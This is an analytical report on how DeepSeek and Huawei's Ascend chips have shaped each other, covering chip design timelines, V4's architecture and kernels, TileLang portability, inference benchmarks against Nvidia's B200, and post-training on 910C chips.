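**960PR.** Which of DeepSeek's requests this chip could reflect depends on whether it uses the same die as the 960DT, which Huawei hasn't disclosed. The two 950 chips share a die even though Huawei scheduled them three quarters apart, so the gap between the 960 chips doesn't show whether they share one too. If they do, the 960PR's circuits were final as early as the 960DT's, and DeepSeek could influence only the memory, the packaging and the number of active cores. Huawei would have to order the memory months before the release, so even these choices were probably becoming fixed by the end of 2026.

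A separate die would have allowed more time for requests. On ordinary timings, a chip released in the third quarter of 2027 would tape out in late 2026, with the RTL freeze around mid-2026. Requests from the first months of work on V4 could have arrived in time for small changes. A separate die is more likely if Shilov's report means that the 960PR has twice the 4-bit speed Huawei originally planned. More 4-bit arithmetic would suit V4, but it would also suit almost any customer that wants a chip for prefill.

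**970.** The engineers had the most room to influence this chip. In September 2025 Huawei was still working out some of its specifications and had set only general targets. If Huawei keeps the original release date, the fourth quarter of 2028, the RTL freeze would fall in the second half of 2027 and tape-out around the start of 2028. In that case, Huawei could still change number formats, communication engines and the balance between cores in autumn 2026. If it instead releases the 970 a year after the 960DT, in early 2028, the freeze could come around the end of 2026, and probably only requests the engineers had already collected would affect the design.

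Once Huawei publishes the 970's final design, it can be compared with the 2025 targets to judge DeepSeek's influence. Doubling the arithmetic and bandwidth would only match those targets. Hardware that puts incoming data in order would be stronger evidence of DeepSeek's influence, as would matrix units that multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one faster than two 8-bit numbers, especially if other chipmakers hadn't done the same. Slower links than planned, with the saved silicon used for matrix units, would also fit DeepSeek's advice, although Huawei could make that choice simply to reduce costs.

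## How have Ascend chips shaped DeepSeek's models and software?

Ascend chips have changed DeepSeek's software a great deal. By September 2026, every TileLang kernel that DeepSeek used in training had a counterpart for Ascend, and Huawei had supplied engineering help. It is harder to show that the chips changed DeepSeek's models. Several of V4's features suit the Ascend 950, but they also suit Nvidia's recent chips, and V4's most elaborate kernel should help most on hardware with slower links than the 950DT has.

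### Did DeepSeek design V4 for Ascend?

In June 2026 Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis judged that DeepSeek had co-designed V4 "in part" for Ascend inference. In discussing the architecture, they give reasons for V4's attention mechanism, reproducible kernels and fused MoE kernel, but none of these reasons is specific to Ascend. One test of their judgement is whether DeepSeek would have made the same choices for Nvidia chips alone.

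The biggest change is in attention, where V4 alternates between two kinds of layer. Compressed sparse attention merges the KV cache entries of every four tokens into one, then reads only the merged entries that look most relevant to the new token. Heavily compressed attention merges the entries of every 128 tokens and reads all the merged entries. For a text of a million tokens, a sparse layer stores about 250,000 merged entries and a heavily compressed layer about 7,800. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Pro's cache at that length is a tenth the size of the cache in its predecessor, V3.2, and each new token takes 27% as much computation.

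A smaller cache saves memory and time on any chip. This especially helps on the 950PR, whose memory is slow, but DeepSeek had already shrunk the cache in V3, which it trained on Nvidia chips. The table applies the same test to V4's other main design choices.

| Choice in V4 | General benefit | Extra reason to choose it for Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller KV cache | Less data to store and read | Slow memory on the 950PR |
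| Reading only selected cache entries | Less computation for long texts | None known |
| 4-bit parameters in the experts | Half the memory of 8-bit parameters | None known, since Nvidia's Blackwell also supports 4 bits |
| No limit on servers per token | More freedom for the router | Large supernodes, though Nvidia's 72-chip systems offer a similar advantage |
| Fused MoE kernel | Less waiting for the network | None, because the 950DT's fast links leave less waiting to remove |
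| Reproducible kernels | Easier debugging and steadier training | None, and one kernel uses a memory feature of Nvidia's chips |

The change to the router is the one Ascend is most likely to have influenced, because a supernode with hundreds of chips on one fast network makes V3's four-server limit unnecessary. But DeepSeek reportedly trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips, and it says it redesigned how it spreads the model over chips to keep training efficient without the limit. It could have made the change with Nvidia hardware in mind.

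V4 also lacks features that would point to Huawei alone. It uses standard 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, for example, instead of Huawei's HiF8.

China AI Dispatch goes much further than Shan and colleagues, saying that DeepSeek built V4 for Huawei's chip. The newsletter quotes unnamed Huawei engineers who say the training side "could not have happened without the Ascend 950 supernode". That is hard to believe, because V4 came out in April 2026 and Huawei didn't plan to ship 950 supernodes in large numbers until the second half of the year. DeepSeek may have used early machines for part of the work, but probably not to train V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens.

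SemiAnalysis's claim that V4 was designed "in part" for Ascend is fair if it means that DeepSeek made sure the model would run well on those chips. DeepSeek tested the fused kernel on Ascend and gave Huawei early access to the model. A model designed for Ascend in a stronger sense would probably give up some speed or accuracy on Nvidia chips to perform better on Huawei's, but there is no public evidence that V4 does this.

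### The scaling format in V3.1

V3.1 is a better example of chips influencing a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek designed the model's number format, UE8M0, for forthcoming Chinese chips. The format applies to the scaling factors that adjust each block of 8-bit values.

An ordinary floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size, and a fraction that makes it more precise. UE8M0 stores only an eight-bit exponent, so a scaling factor must be a power of two, such as ½, 1, 2 or 4. The 8-bit values being scaled keep their sign and three fraction bits.

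This simplifies the hardware, because a chip can multiply a number by a power of two just by adding to the number's exponent, which takes a small adder instead of a full multiplier. The factors also take up one byte each, compared with four in V3, where one factor for every 128 one-byte values added about 3% to the storage. With one-byte factors, a chip can have a separate factor for every 32 values without using more storage, as the microscaling standard specifies.

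A factor restricted to powers of two fits the data slightly less well. Suppose the largest value in a block is 1,000, and the 8-bit format can hold numbers up to 448. An unrestricted factor of 1,000 ÷ 448, or about 2.23, would make the largest value fit exactly. The smallest power of two that works is 4, because dividing 1,000 by 2 gives 500, which is still too large. Dividing by 4 turns the largest value into 250 and leaves the top of the range unused. The smallest non-zero value the block can hold is then about 0.008, compared with about 0.004 for the unrestricted factor.

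The loss is less than a factor of two and affects only values that are tiny compared with the largest in their block. Other values have a rounding error of at most about 6% with either kind of factor. DeepSeek also trained V3.1 with the restricted factors, so the model could adapt to them.

If DeepSeek was thinking of a Huawei chip, it must have been the 950, because the 910C can't multiply 8-bit floating-point numbers. But the microscaling standard uses the same factors, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips support them. DeepSeek wrote in V3.1's model card that the purpose was compatibility with microscaling. In 2024, it had already restricted some of V3's factors to powers of two to avoid extra rounding errors when it rearranged matrices. Chinese chips seem to have given DeepSeek a reason to extend a method it already used, and the result also runs well on Nvidia's newer hardware.

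### A kernel that works in waves

V4's fused MoE kernel merges four stages that ordinary software runs one after another. Dispatch sends the tokens to their experts, two rounds of matrix multiplication follow, and combine brings the results back. When the stages run in sequence, the matrix units sit idle during dispatch and combine, and the network sits idle during the multiplications.

An earlier system called Comet overlaps dispatch with the first multiplication, and combine with the second. However, all the experts have to finish the first half before any of them can start the second. DeepSeek instead divides the experts into small groups, called waves, and lets each wave go through every stage without waiting for the others:

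1. The chip receives the tokens for wave 1.
2. It computes wave 1 while it receives the tokens for wave 2.
3. It computes wave 2 while it sends back the results of wave 1 and receives the tokens for wave 3.
4. The pattern continues until the chip has computed the last wave and sent back its results.

Suppose there are four waves, and each takes 1 millisecond to receive, 3 to compute and 1 to send back. Run one after another, they take 4 × (1 + 3 + 1) = 20 milliseconds. With overlap, only the first delivery and the last return add to the computing time, so the total is 1 + 4 × 3 + 1 = 14 milliseconds, about 1.4 times as fast. Smaller waves would shorten the first delivery and last return, and the total would approach the 12 milliseconds of pure computation.

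DeepSeek reports that this scheme ran general inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong kernels that don't fuse the stages. It was up to 1.96 times as fast in work where delays matter most, such as serving fast agents or generating answers for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a few long answers often keep running after the rest of a batch has finished, and the small waves help keep the chip busy.

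Overlap alone can't do much better. If the kernel hides all the communication, the speedup is

(computation + communication) ÷ computation = 1 + communication ÷ computation.

DeepSeek found that communication takes less time than computation in V4's MoE layers, so overlapping the two can speed up those layers by less than a factor of 2. Shan and colleagues cite a theoretical speedup of 1.92 for V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, which implies that communication takes 92% as long as computation.

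The same formula suggests a much smaller gain on Huawei's decode chip, the 950DT. By DeepSeek's balance rule, V4-Pro's expert traffic on that chip takes about a sixth as long as the computation, so hiding all of the traffic behind the computation would make the layer only about 1.17 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because the rule leaves out network delays, which matter a lot when batches are small. Still, DeepSeek says it wanted high performance from systems with less bandwidth, which describes the H800 better than the 950DT.

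DeepSeek validated the scheme on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, but it reported one set of speedups for both and didn't name the Ascend model. It released only the CUDA version, called MegaMoE, as part of its matrix library DeepGEMM, so outsiders could check the result on Nvidia's hardware but not on Huawei's. The kernel shows that DeepSeek was developing for Ascend before V4 came out, although it still released code for Nvidia first.

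### How Huawei fitted its software to V4

Huawei did much of the adapting itself. Shan and colleagues examined how this worked by recording what a 950DT did while it ran V4-Flash.

Sparse attention is hard to schedule because the amount of work keeps changing: conversations differ in length, and the model reads different cache entries for each one. Before the attention kernels can start, a processor has to divide the work among the chip's cores. On Nvidia's hardware, a library such as FlashInfer does this planning on the server's main processor, but a chip's cores may sit idle if they have to wait for outside instructions.

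Huawei moved the planning to the AI CPU, a small general-purpose processor inside the Ascend chip that handles work with many conditions and branches better than the matrix and vector cores do. Once per decode step, it reads each conversation's length and cache location and writes a plan that assigns each core a share of the work. The attention kernels then reuse the plan across layers. In the recording, the planning took a tiny fraction of the total time and ran entirely in parallel with other work. Shan and colleagues expect the planning to matter more with longer texts, where there is more work to divide.

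For the MoE layers, Huawei used the fused operators it had introduced in 2024, which merge communication with computation. The recording shows separate operators for dispatch and combine, so Huawei's launch software apparently didn't run the whole layer as a single kernel, as MegaMoE does. The software also ran the shared expert, which every token uses, at the same time as the experts the router had picked, so the shared expert added no extra time.

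None of this required DeepSeek to change V4. The AI CPU is a general part of the chip, and the fused operators are older than V4. But Huawei's work made V4 less dependent on Nvidia's software. Only CUDA could run V3 and R1 properly from the day they came out, according to Shan and colleagues, while both CUDA and CANN could do so for V4.

### TileLang and one operation on two chips

TileLang lets engineers write fast kernels without learning each chip's own language in full. A team at Peking University originally developed it on top of TVM, an open-source compiler. V4's complicated architecture would have required hundreds of small operations, each with its own overhead, so DeepSeek's engineers used TileLang to write larger kernels that replaced most of them.

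Matrix multiplication is a good example of how the language works. To multiply two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an engineer could write a TileLang program with these steps:

1. Divide the result into 1,024 tiles of 128 by 128 numbers and share them out among the cores.
2. For each tile, copy a small piece of each input matrix into fast memory on the chip.
3. Multiply the two pieces and add the product to the tile's running total.
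4. Repeat this along the full length of the matrices, fetching the next pieces during each multiplication.
5. Convert the finished tile to the right number format and write it to main memory.

The engineer decides where the data go and the order of the work. The compiler then produces the instructions for a particular chip, as 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！* explains. For this program, the main differences would be as follows.

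| Step | Nvidia H800 | Ascend 950PR |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing out the tiles | About 8 for each of 132 cores | 32 for each of 32 matrix cores |
| Fast memory for the input pieces | Memory shared by the threads on a core | Buffers inside the matrix core |
| Multiplication | Nvidia's matrix instructions, called WGMMA | Matrix operations in Ascend C, Huawei's kernel language |
| Final conversion | General-purpose units in the same core | Conversion unit in the matrix core, or the vector cores |

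雷峰网, a Chinese technology news site, says that a kernel like this takes about 30 lines in TileLang and would usually take more than 500 in CUDA. Its claim that one set of code can run on every chip is too optimistic. The best tile size depends on how much fast memory each core has, and a division of work that suits 132 small cores may not suit 32 large ones. Engineers can port the program quickly but may still have to rewrite parts of it to make it fast.

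TileLang didn't start as a tool for Huawei's chips alone. Its official package page, *TileLang*, includes matrix multiplication benchmarks on Nvidia and AMD hardware. DeepSeek also aligned the compiler's rules with those of Nvidia's tools, so that a TileLang kernel could give bit-for-bit the same result as one written by hand in CUDA.

### The code released in September 2026

DeepSeek and Huawei had been moving towards a shared set of tools for at least a year. On 29 September 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, an experimental model. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN* reported that it supported Ascend chips from the first day. DeepSeek published the model's main kernels in both TileLang and CUDA, and recommended TileLang for quick research prototypes. On the same day, the TileLang project released an Ascend version of the language.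 SourcePulse's *tilelang-ascend* notes that the developers of this version had tested it on earlier generations of Ascend hardware and thanked Huawei and Peking University for their support.

By September 2026, TileLang had grown well beyond a prototyping tool, and DeepSeek said that most of the kernels for training the V4 models used it. The company's 30 September release added Ascend 950 support to TileLang and five libraries. The table combines DeepSeek's descriptions, as published by DoNews, with the repositories that Shan and Patel link to.

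| Component | Job | Repository for the Ascend code |
|---|---|---|
| TileLang | Compiles kernels | Shared with other chips |
| DeepGEMM | Multiplies matrices | Separate, for Ascend only |
| DeepEP | Moves data between many chips | Separate, for Ascend only |
| TileKernels | Handles routing, number conversion and other supporting work | Shared with Nvidia |
| FlashMLA | Runs sparse attention | Shared with Nvidia |
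| DeepSelect | Selects data, such as the highest-scoring entries in a list | Shared with Nvidia |

The division makes sense because matrix multiplication and communication depend most on a chip's special hardware, which leaves less code to share. The original version of DeepSeek's *DeepGEMM* requires a recent Nvidia chip and Nvidia's software. The announcement doesn't say whether the Ascend version includes the fused MoE kernel.

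The documentation for *TileKernels* (Wang, Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a second backend for Ascend. The library chooses between the two backends automatically when a program runs, so a researcher can call the same Python function on either chip without knowing which kernel is running. This suggests that DeepSeek wrote separate Ascend versions of at least some kernels behind a common interface, instead of compiling one source for both chips. DeepSeek also said in its announcement that each TileLang kernel has a "corresponding" high-performance implementation on Ascend, which is consistent with this.

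*TileKernels* thanks Huawei for technical support and engineering expertise throughout the development of the Ascend backend. This is more specific than the praise in DeepSeek's announcement because it ties Huawei's engineers to one piece of software. Engineers from Huawei might have done this kind of work at DeepSeek's offices. *TileKernels* names sixteen authors, up from seven in an earlier version, but the list doesn't give their employers, so it is unclear whether any work for Huawei.

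DeepSeek says the new components come close to the hardware's limits in many key tests. In December it then released its production inference code for Ascend, TechNode reported.

### Portable, or tied to Huawei?

DeepSeek's V4 ran well on Nvidia's chips from the day of its release. It was almost unusable on AMD's chips at first, but engineers fixed this within weeks without changing the model. These results don't support China AI Dispatch's argument that DeepSeek can't easily reverse its move to Huawei because nobody can "un-design" a model built around another chip's memory and network.

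DeepSeek's software has also become more portable. Its main libraries ran only on Nvidia's chips before the Ascend releases, and now they also run on Huawei's. TileLang officially supports AMD and Apple chips too. Moore Threads, a Chinese chipmaker that competes with Huawei, announced support for TileKernels on V4's launch day, according to GMT8 Press' *Moore Thread TileLang-MUSA Day-0 supports DeepSeek-V4 all new TileKernels* (2026). *TileKernels* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also has a version for MetaX, another Chinese company.

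DeepSeek seems to want software that isn't tied to Huawei, since it could have written its kernels directly in Ascend C. *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限* quotes the company as saying that the first step towards an independent software ecosystem is a general language that is easy to program and gets the most out of the hardware. DeepSeek hopes the Ascend version of its toolkit will be an example for other AI chips.

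Switching chips still takes a lot of work, even with portable code. To move training from Nvidia to Ascend, engineers have to replace every call to Nvidia's communication library with one to Huawei's, and the two differ in their commands, performance and how they handle failures. 雷峰网 warns that a mistake in a single operation could ruin a training run without causing an obvious error. Ascend's cores may also add numbers in a different order from Nvidia's, which would make it harder to check a new kernel by looking for an exact match with the CUDA version's output. Engineers would face similar work with any third supplier, and for now only Huawei is known to have given DeepSeek this much help.

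Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's software by 2028, or even 2027. If they are right, chip supply and political pressure will probably be the main causes, since the code lets DeepSeek use Nvidia's hardware whenever it can get it. The engineering that each generation of chips requires ties DeepSeek to Huawei more than the code does. The Ascend backend in *TileKernels* lists only the 950 as supported hardware, and DeepSeek will probably need Huawei's help again to get the most out of the 960.

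## How well do Ascend chips run and train DeepSeek's models?

Ascend chips run DeepSeek's models well enough for a large commercial service, but each 950DT does only about a third as much inference work as an Nvidia B200. There is much less evidence on training. An outside team has post-trained V4 on Ascend chips, and DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 on them. However, nobody has publicly shown that a DeepSeek model was trained on Huawei's hardware during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text.

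### Production figures from December 2026

DeepSeek serves its models with DeepInfer. It released the code on 20 October 2026 with support for both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On 1 December it added the version it uses on Ascend and published figures from two hours of real traffic to V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek listed the hardware as "950DT-PC16 UBL128", which is probably the 128-chip supernode that DeepSeek and Huawei developed together.

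Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second, TechNode reported. *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026) reports that 90% of requests got their first token within 459 milliseconds.

These figures show that Ascend can handle DeepSeek's real traffic with short waits. But two hours is too short to show how often the chips fail, and results for a Flash model may not carry over to the much larger V4-Pro.

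### Why caching makes comparison difficult

Most of those 98,000 tokens needed no new calculation. A chatbot or agent usually resends the whole conversation with each message, so DeepSeek keeps the KV cache from earlier requests and loads the old part instead of computing it again. During the two hours, 97.2% of input tokens came from the cache, according to 凤凰网. An average request therefore left the chips with

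98,440 × (1 − 0.972) ≈ 2,760 new tokens.

At full load, each chip can process 26,030 new tokens a second during prefill. At that rate, the 2,760 uncached tokens take about 0.1 seconds, while the whole prompt would take 3.8 seconds. Several chips may share one prompt, so the real times will differ, but without the cache the chips would have to do about 36 times as much computation. The wait for the first token is short largely because of DeepSeek's caching, and it would be much longer for users who send entirely new documents.

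DeepSeek also published a prefill rate of 929,600 tokens a second that includes cached tokens. This is the uncached rate of 26,030 tokens a second divided by 0.028, the share of input that wasn't cached, so it isn't a separate measurement of the chip. If only half of the input were cached, the same hardware would reach about 52,000 tokens a second by this measure. A fair comparison between two chips has to leave out cached tokens or use the same share of them for both.

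The cache also affects the figure that drew the most attention in China, DeepSeek's estimate that each 950DT earns 117.9 yuan (about $17) an hour. The estimate assumes 80% load and off-peak prices (大G看科技, 2026, *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通*). DeepSeek charges 1 yuan per million new input tokens and 0.02 yuan per million cached ones, so revenue would change with prices or users' habits even if the chip stayed the same.

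### How the 950DT compares with Nvidia's B200

DeepSeek's table includes an unnamed competitor that earned 318.1 yuan an hour per chip, 2.7 times as much as the 950DT. 赵 infers that it was Nvidia's B200 or GB200, because DeepInfer lists that generation among its supported hardware. The 950DT had 33% of the competitor's throughput in prefill and 42% in decode, according to 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026).

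Charts in the DeepInfer repository provide the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison. DeepSeek tested both chips in the same setup, with the experts spread across 64 chips and a context of about 130,000 tokens. Both tests also used speculative decoding, in which the system drafts a few tokens ahead, here three, and the main model checks them all at once. The acceptance rate was 75%. The table shows decode throughput in tokens per second per chip, as read off the charts by eye in 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*.

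| Answers in progress per chip | 950DT | B200 | 950DT as a share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

The 950DT nearly matches the B200 with eight users but falls behind with more. 钛媒体 credits good software for the small gap at low load. But the table compares the chips at the same number of users and doesn't account for how fast each user gets an answer. When the load rises from 8 to 32 users, each user's speed falls by about 37% on the 950DT and only 9% on the B200, so the B200 has a lot of spare capacity with eight users.

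An operator would normally choose a speed per user and then put as many users on each chip as that speed allows. At DeepSeek's production speed of 138 tokens a second per user, interpolating between the rows gives a total of about 8,300 tokens a second for the 950DT and 26,100 for the B200. The 950DT could therefore serve about 60 users and the B200 about 190, which puts the 950DT at about 32% of the B200's capacity. The figure is roughly 30% at the other speeds where the two sets of results overlap, so the gap hardly depends on load. These estimates are rough, especially at the fastest speeds, where a small error in reading the chart changes the result noticeably.

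The results for prefill are similar. When DeepSeek increased the batch from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens per chip, the 950DT's throughput rose from 29,900 to 31,900 tokens a second and the B200's from 79,500 to 87,500. The 950DT stayed at between 36 and 38% of the B200's throughput.

The 950DT does better than its peak arithmetic speed suggests because it uses a larger share of that speed than the B200 does. 钛媒体 compares a version with a peak of 804 TFLOP/s at 8 bits, only 18% of the B200's 4,500, though its memory is about half as fast as the B200's. According to 赵, DeepSeek's sparse-attention kernel for prefill reaches 425 TFLOP/s on the Ascend 950 and 1,350 on the B200. After an update in late November, the Ascend version ran at 98.5% of the chip's peak. If the B200's 16-bit peak is half its 8-bit peak, as is usual, the B200 version reaches only about 60%. DeepSeek can therefore gain almost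 nothing more by tuning this kernel for the 950, and would need a different algorithm or a better chip to make it much faster.

All these measurements come from DeepSeek, which has reasons to present Ascend favorably. The published code will let outsiders repeat the tests, but independent results are scarce. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, a public benchmark, covered five Nvidia and AMD systems in July 2026 but no Ascend chips.

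Shan and Patel, also at SemiAnalysis, tested a 950PR with 28 matrix cores and 56 vector cores in October. They timed small memory reads as they increased the number of tasks, each of which needed its own core. Each read took about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 tasks and 182 with 56. With 64 tasks it took 391, because eight tasks had to wait for a free core. Kernel writers can use such results to decide how to divide work among cores, but the results can't be converted into tokens per second for a DeepSeek model.

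Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* estimates that one B300, a newer relative of the B200, has the inference capacity of three to five Ascend chips. This estimate is modeled, not tested, but it fits DeepSeek's ratio of about three to one. Huawei may even have fallen further behind Nvidia per chip. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the older 910C delivered 60% of the H100's inference performance. The tests were different, so the two ratios are only loosely comparable.

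### Post-training V4 on the 910C

Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in inference by June 2026 but were struggling with training, which is more complex, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). The most detailed evidence about DeepSeek's models comes from *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a study in which the AI Training Platform Team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute post-trained V4 on supernodes of 910C chips.

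The team wanted to make V4 better at operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and delivery routes. They first trained the model on more text about the subject, then on about 10,000 worked examples. They adjusted all of the model's parameters, which takes far more memory than the common shortcut of training a small add-on. They tested the method on V4-Flash, then applied it to V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. V4-Pro's average score on four benchmarks rose from 70.2% to 77.3%, so the chips calculated accurately enough to improve the model.

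The cluster had about 1,000 chips if, as seems likely, this was the post-training project that James described, citing the Shenzhen government.

*SLAI T-Rex* measures speed as model FLOPs utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that goes into calculations the model requires. The team started with an open-source setup that reached 11.67% utilisation on V4-Pro, and raised this to 34.22%. At the 910C's peak of about 780 TFLOP/s, useful work per chip rose from roughly 91 to 267 TFLOP/s.

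The whole gain came from software. The team first recorded where the time went in a training step. It then changed how it divided the model between chips, overlapped data transfers with computation, and rewrote slow kernels, partly with an AI agent called AuraKernel.

| Activity | Share of device time |
|---|---|
| Computation | 47.8% |
| Combining results from split matrices and from parallel copies of the model | 25.2% |
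| Passing data between groups of layers on different chips | 19.2% |
| Sending tokens to experts and back | 7.6% |
| Other communication | 0.2% |

Communication took more than half the time, but little of that was expert traffic, the subject of many of DeepSeek's hardware requests. The team attributes this to the supernode's fast links. The result supports the earlier estimate that the 910C already has more bandwidth than V4-Pro's experts need.

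Limited memory was a bigger problem. Each processor had 64 gigabytes, so the initial setup split many of the model's matrices across four processors, which then had to keep exchanging partial results. The team cut the number to two for the attention layers. It also moved some of the data used for updating parameters to the host computer's memory and fetched it back in pieces. Even so, peak memory use was 52 to 55 gigabytes per processor. This ruled out DualPipeV, a schedule related to the one DeepSeek developed for V3, because it keeps two sections of the model on each processor. DualPipeV would also have brought little benefit, since its main purpose is to hide expert traffic.

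Data movement on the vector cores was a bottleneck in the computing time. Kernels on these cores took 36.5% of that time, but while they ran, the arithmetic circuits were busy only about 15% of the time. The circuits that load data were busy about 68% of the time and those that store it about 40%, for a combined busy time about 7.4 times that of the arithmetic circuits. The matrix cores were busy more than 95% of the time when they multiplied the experts' parameters.

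Much of this memory traffic came from poorly adapted software. One training step launched 206,503 kernels, including 40,063 that only converted numbers between formats. Each one loaded data, did very little with it and wrote it back. Merging these kernels keeps the data on the chip and avoids many of these reads and writes.

Sparse attention is harder to fix because the chip has to collect selected cache entries from scattered locations in memory. Its backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the attention parameters, took 17% of computing time, more than any other single operation. The Ascend 950 can read smaller blocks of memory and run many independent threads, so it should handle this work better, but the study tested only the 910C.

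### Why pretraining is a harder test

Each step of full-parameter post-training resembles a step of pretraining, so *SLAI T-Rex* is good evidence that 910C chips can hold V4-Pro and perform every operation needed to train it.

Pretraining takes far more of these steps. By a common rule of thumb, training requires six operations per token for each parameter the model uses. If V4-Pro uses at least as many as V3, which uses 37 billion, then training it on 33 trillion tokens takes at least

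6 × 37 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

At 267 TFLOP/s per chip, 1,000 chips would need more than ten months even if none failed. A company in a hurry would use tens of thousands of chips, which would make failures much more frequent.

Post-training also starts with a model that already works, so if a run goes wrong, the team can return to the original and try again without losing much. In pretraining, there is no finished version of the model to compare with. The *SLAI T-Rex* results don't show whether Huawei and DeepSeek have solved the problems that stopped the R2 run in 2025.

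### What hardware trained V4?

DeepSeek most likely pretrained V4 on Nvidia chips. Some online accounts overstate Ascend's role. A blog post, *DeepSeek V4 on Huawei's Ascend 950*, emphasises that the V4 technical report mentions Ascend alongside Nvidia as validated hardware, but even the post describes this as validation for inference. The technical report supports only the narrower claim that DeepSeek tested its fused MoE kernel on both kinds of chip. Engineers can do that on a few machines, so the test is no evidence that Ascend chips were used to pretrain the model.

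The evidence that DeepSeek trains its models on Nvidia chips is indirect. An unnamed US official said that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips, and the newspaper STAR Market Daily, cited by TechNode, said that Ascend had mainly supported inference for DeepSeek. Given the export ban, DeepSeek may never confirm that it used Nvidia chips.

### The plan to train V5

STAR Market Daily reported on 3 November that DeepSeek would train V5 on Ascend. A month later, 赵 wrote that multiple sources expected DeepSeek to use the "next generation" of Ascend chips. That could mean the 950, as in Li's account, or the 960, which would delay training until 2027. Neither 赵 nor TechNode reports that training has begun.

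"Trained on Ascend" is also vague, because DeepSeek could say it of V5 even if it pretrained the model on Nvidia chips and only post-trained it on Ascend. To show that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's in training, DeepSeek would have to pretrain a large model entirely on them. It would also help to know how many chips the run used, how often it stopped and what utilisation it reached. A run that succeeded only by taking twice as long as planned, or with a team of Huawei engineers constantly on hand, would be progress since R2, but few other customers could copy it.

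### How to tell a better chip from better software

A successful V5 would not by itself show that DeepSeek's advice improved Huawei's chips. *SLAI T-Rex* nearly tripled training speed on chips that were already on sale, so even a large improvement can come entirely from software. A new chip can also be faster because it has more computing power, memory and bandwidth. If a 960DT runs V4.1 Flash about twice as fast as a 950DT, it will only have met its specification.

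A convincing test would have to isolate a feature that DeepSeek asked for:

1. Engineers tune the same model on the old and new chips until the main kernels run close to the hardware's limits on both.
2. They compare the chips at the same speed per user, without cached input, and work out how much of the gain the extra arithmetic, memory speed and link bandwidth explain.
3. They run the new chip with and without the requested feature.
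4. They repeat the test with a model from another lab, to see whether the feature helps DeepSeek's designs in particular.

More precise accumulation would be a good feature to test. If a future Ascend chip's matrix units were precise enough on their own, engineers could train a model with and without DeepSeek's software workaround for imprecise sums. If accuracy stayed the same and each step took, say, 10% less time without the workaround, the gain would come from the new circuits, since removing the workaround on an older chip would make the results less accurate.

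DeepSeek's sparse-attention kernel for prefill could be another test. It already runs at 98.5% of the 950's peak, so if it speeds up on the new chip by much more than the increase in peak speed, either the algorithm or something else in the hardware must have changed. Engineers can check the published code for changes to the algorithm. If the hardware changed, only records of the design process could show whether Huawei changed it because DeepSeek asked.

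## How does the arrangement compare with other partnerships between AI labs and chipmakers?

DeepSeek's reported role at Huawei most resembles OpenAI's role at the American chipmaker AMD. In both cases the chipmaker owns the design, the lab explains what its future models will need, and rival labs can buy the finished chip. Labs have more control in some other arrangements. OpenAI also designs a chip of its own with Broadcom's help, and Google DeepMind belongs to the same company as the engineers who design its chips.

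### Google DeepMind and the TPU

Google has used its own AI accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), for more than a decade. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, can take a request to the chip designers without negotiating a contract.

The best-known example of Google's AI researchers shaping its TPU chips is the number format bfloat16. Google Brain, which merged with DeepMind in 2023, devised the format, and Google built it into its second TPU, announced in 2017. A standard 16-bit number has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, and can't exceed 65,504. Many values in training are too large or too small for that range, so engineers have to rescale them. Bfloat16 has eight exponent bits, as many as a 32-bit number, and seven fraction bits. It therefore covers about the same range as the 32-bit format but rounds more coarsely, and neural networks tolerate the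 coarser rounding well.

The format also saves silicon. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of significant bits, which is one more than the number of fraction bits because the leading 1 is implied. The areas for bfloat16, standard 16-bit and 32-bit numbers are therefore in the ratio

8² : 11² : 24² = 64 : 121 : 576.

A bfloat16 multiplier takes up about half the area of a standard 16-bit multiplier and a ninth of the area of a 32-bit one. Nvidia and Intel later added the format to their own chips, so a feature that suited one company's researchers proved useful to most of the industry.

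Google DeepMind has also changed a TPU circuit directly. In May 2025 it announced that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and improves code, had removed unnecessary bits from a circuit for matrix multiplication. The TPU designers checked the change and put it into an upcoming chip. An outside lab normally couldn't do this because it wouldn't have access to the chip's RTL code.

Google's rivals can use the TPU too. Anthropic, which competes with Google DeepMind, announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million TPUs through Google's cloud. Programmers mostly program the chip with Google's numerical library JAX and a compiler called XLA.

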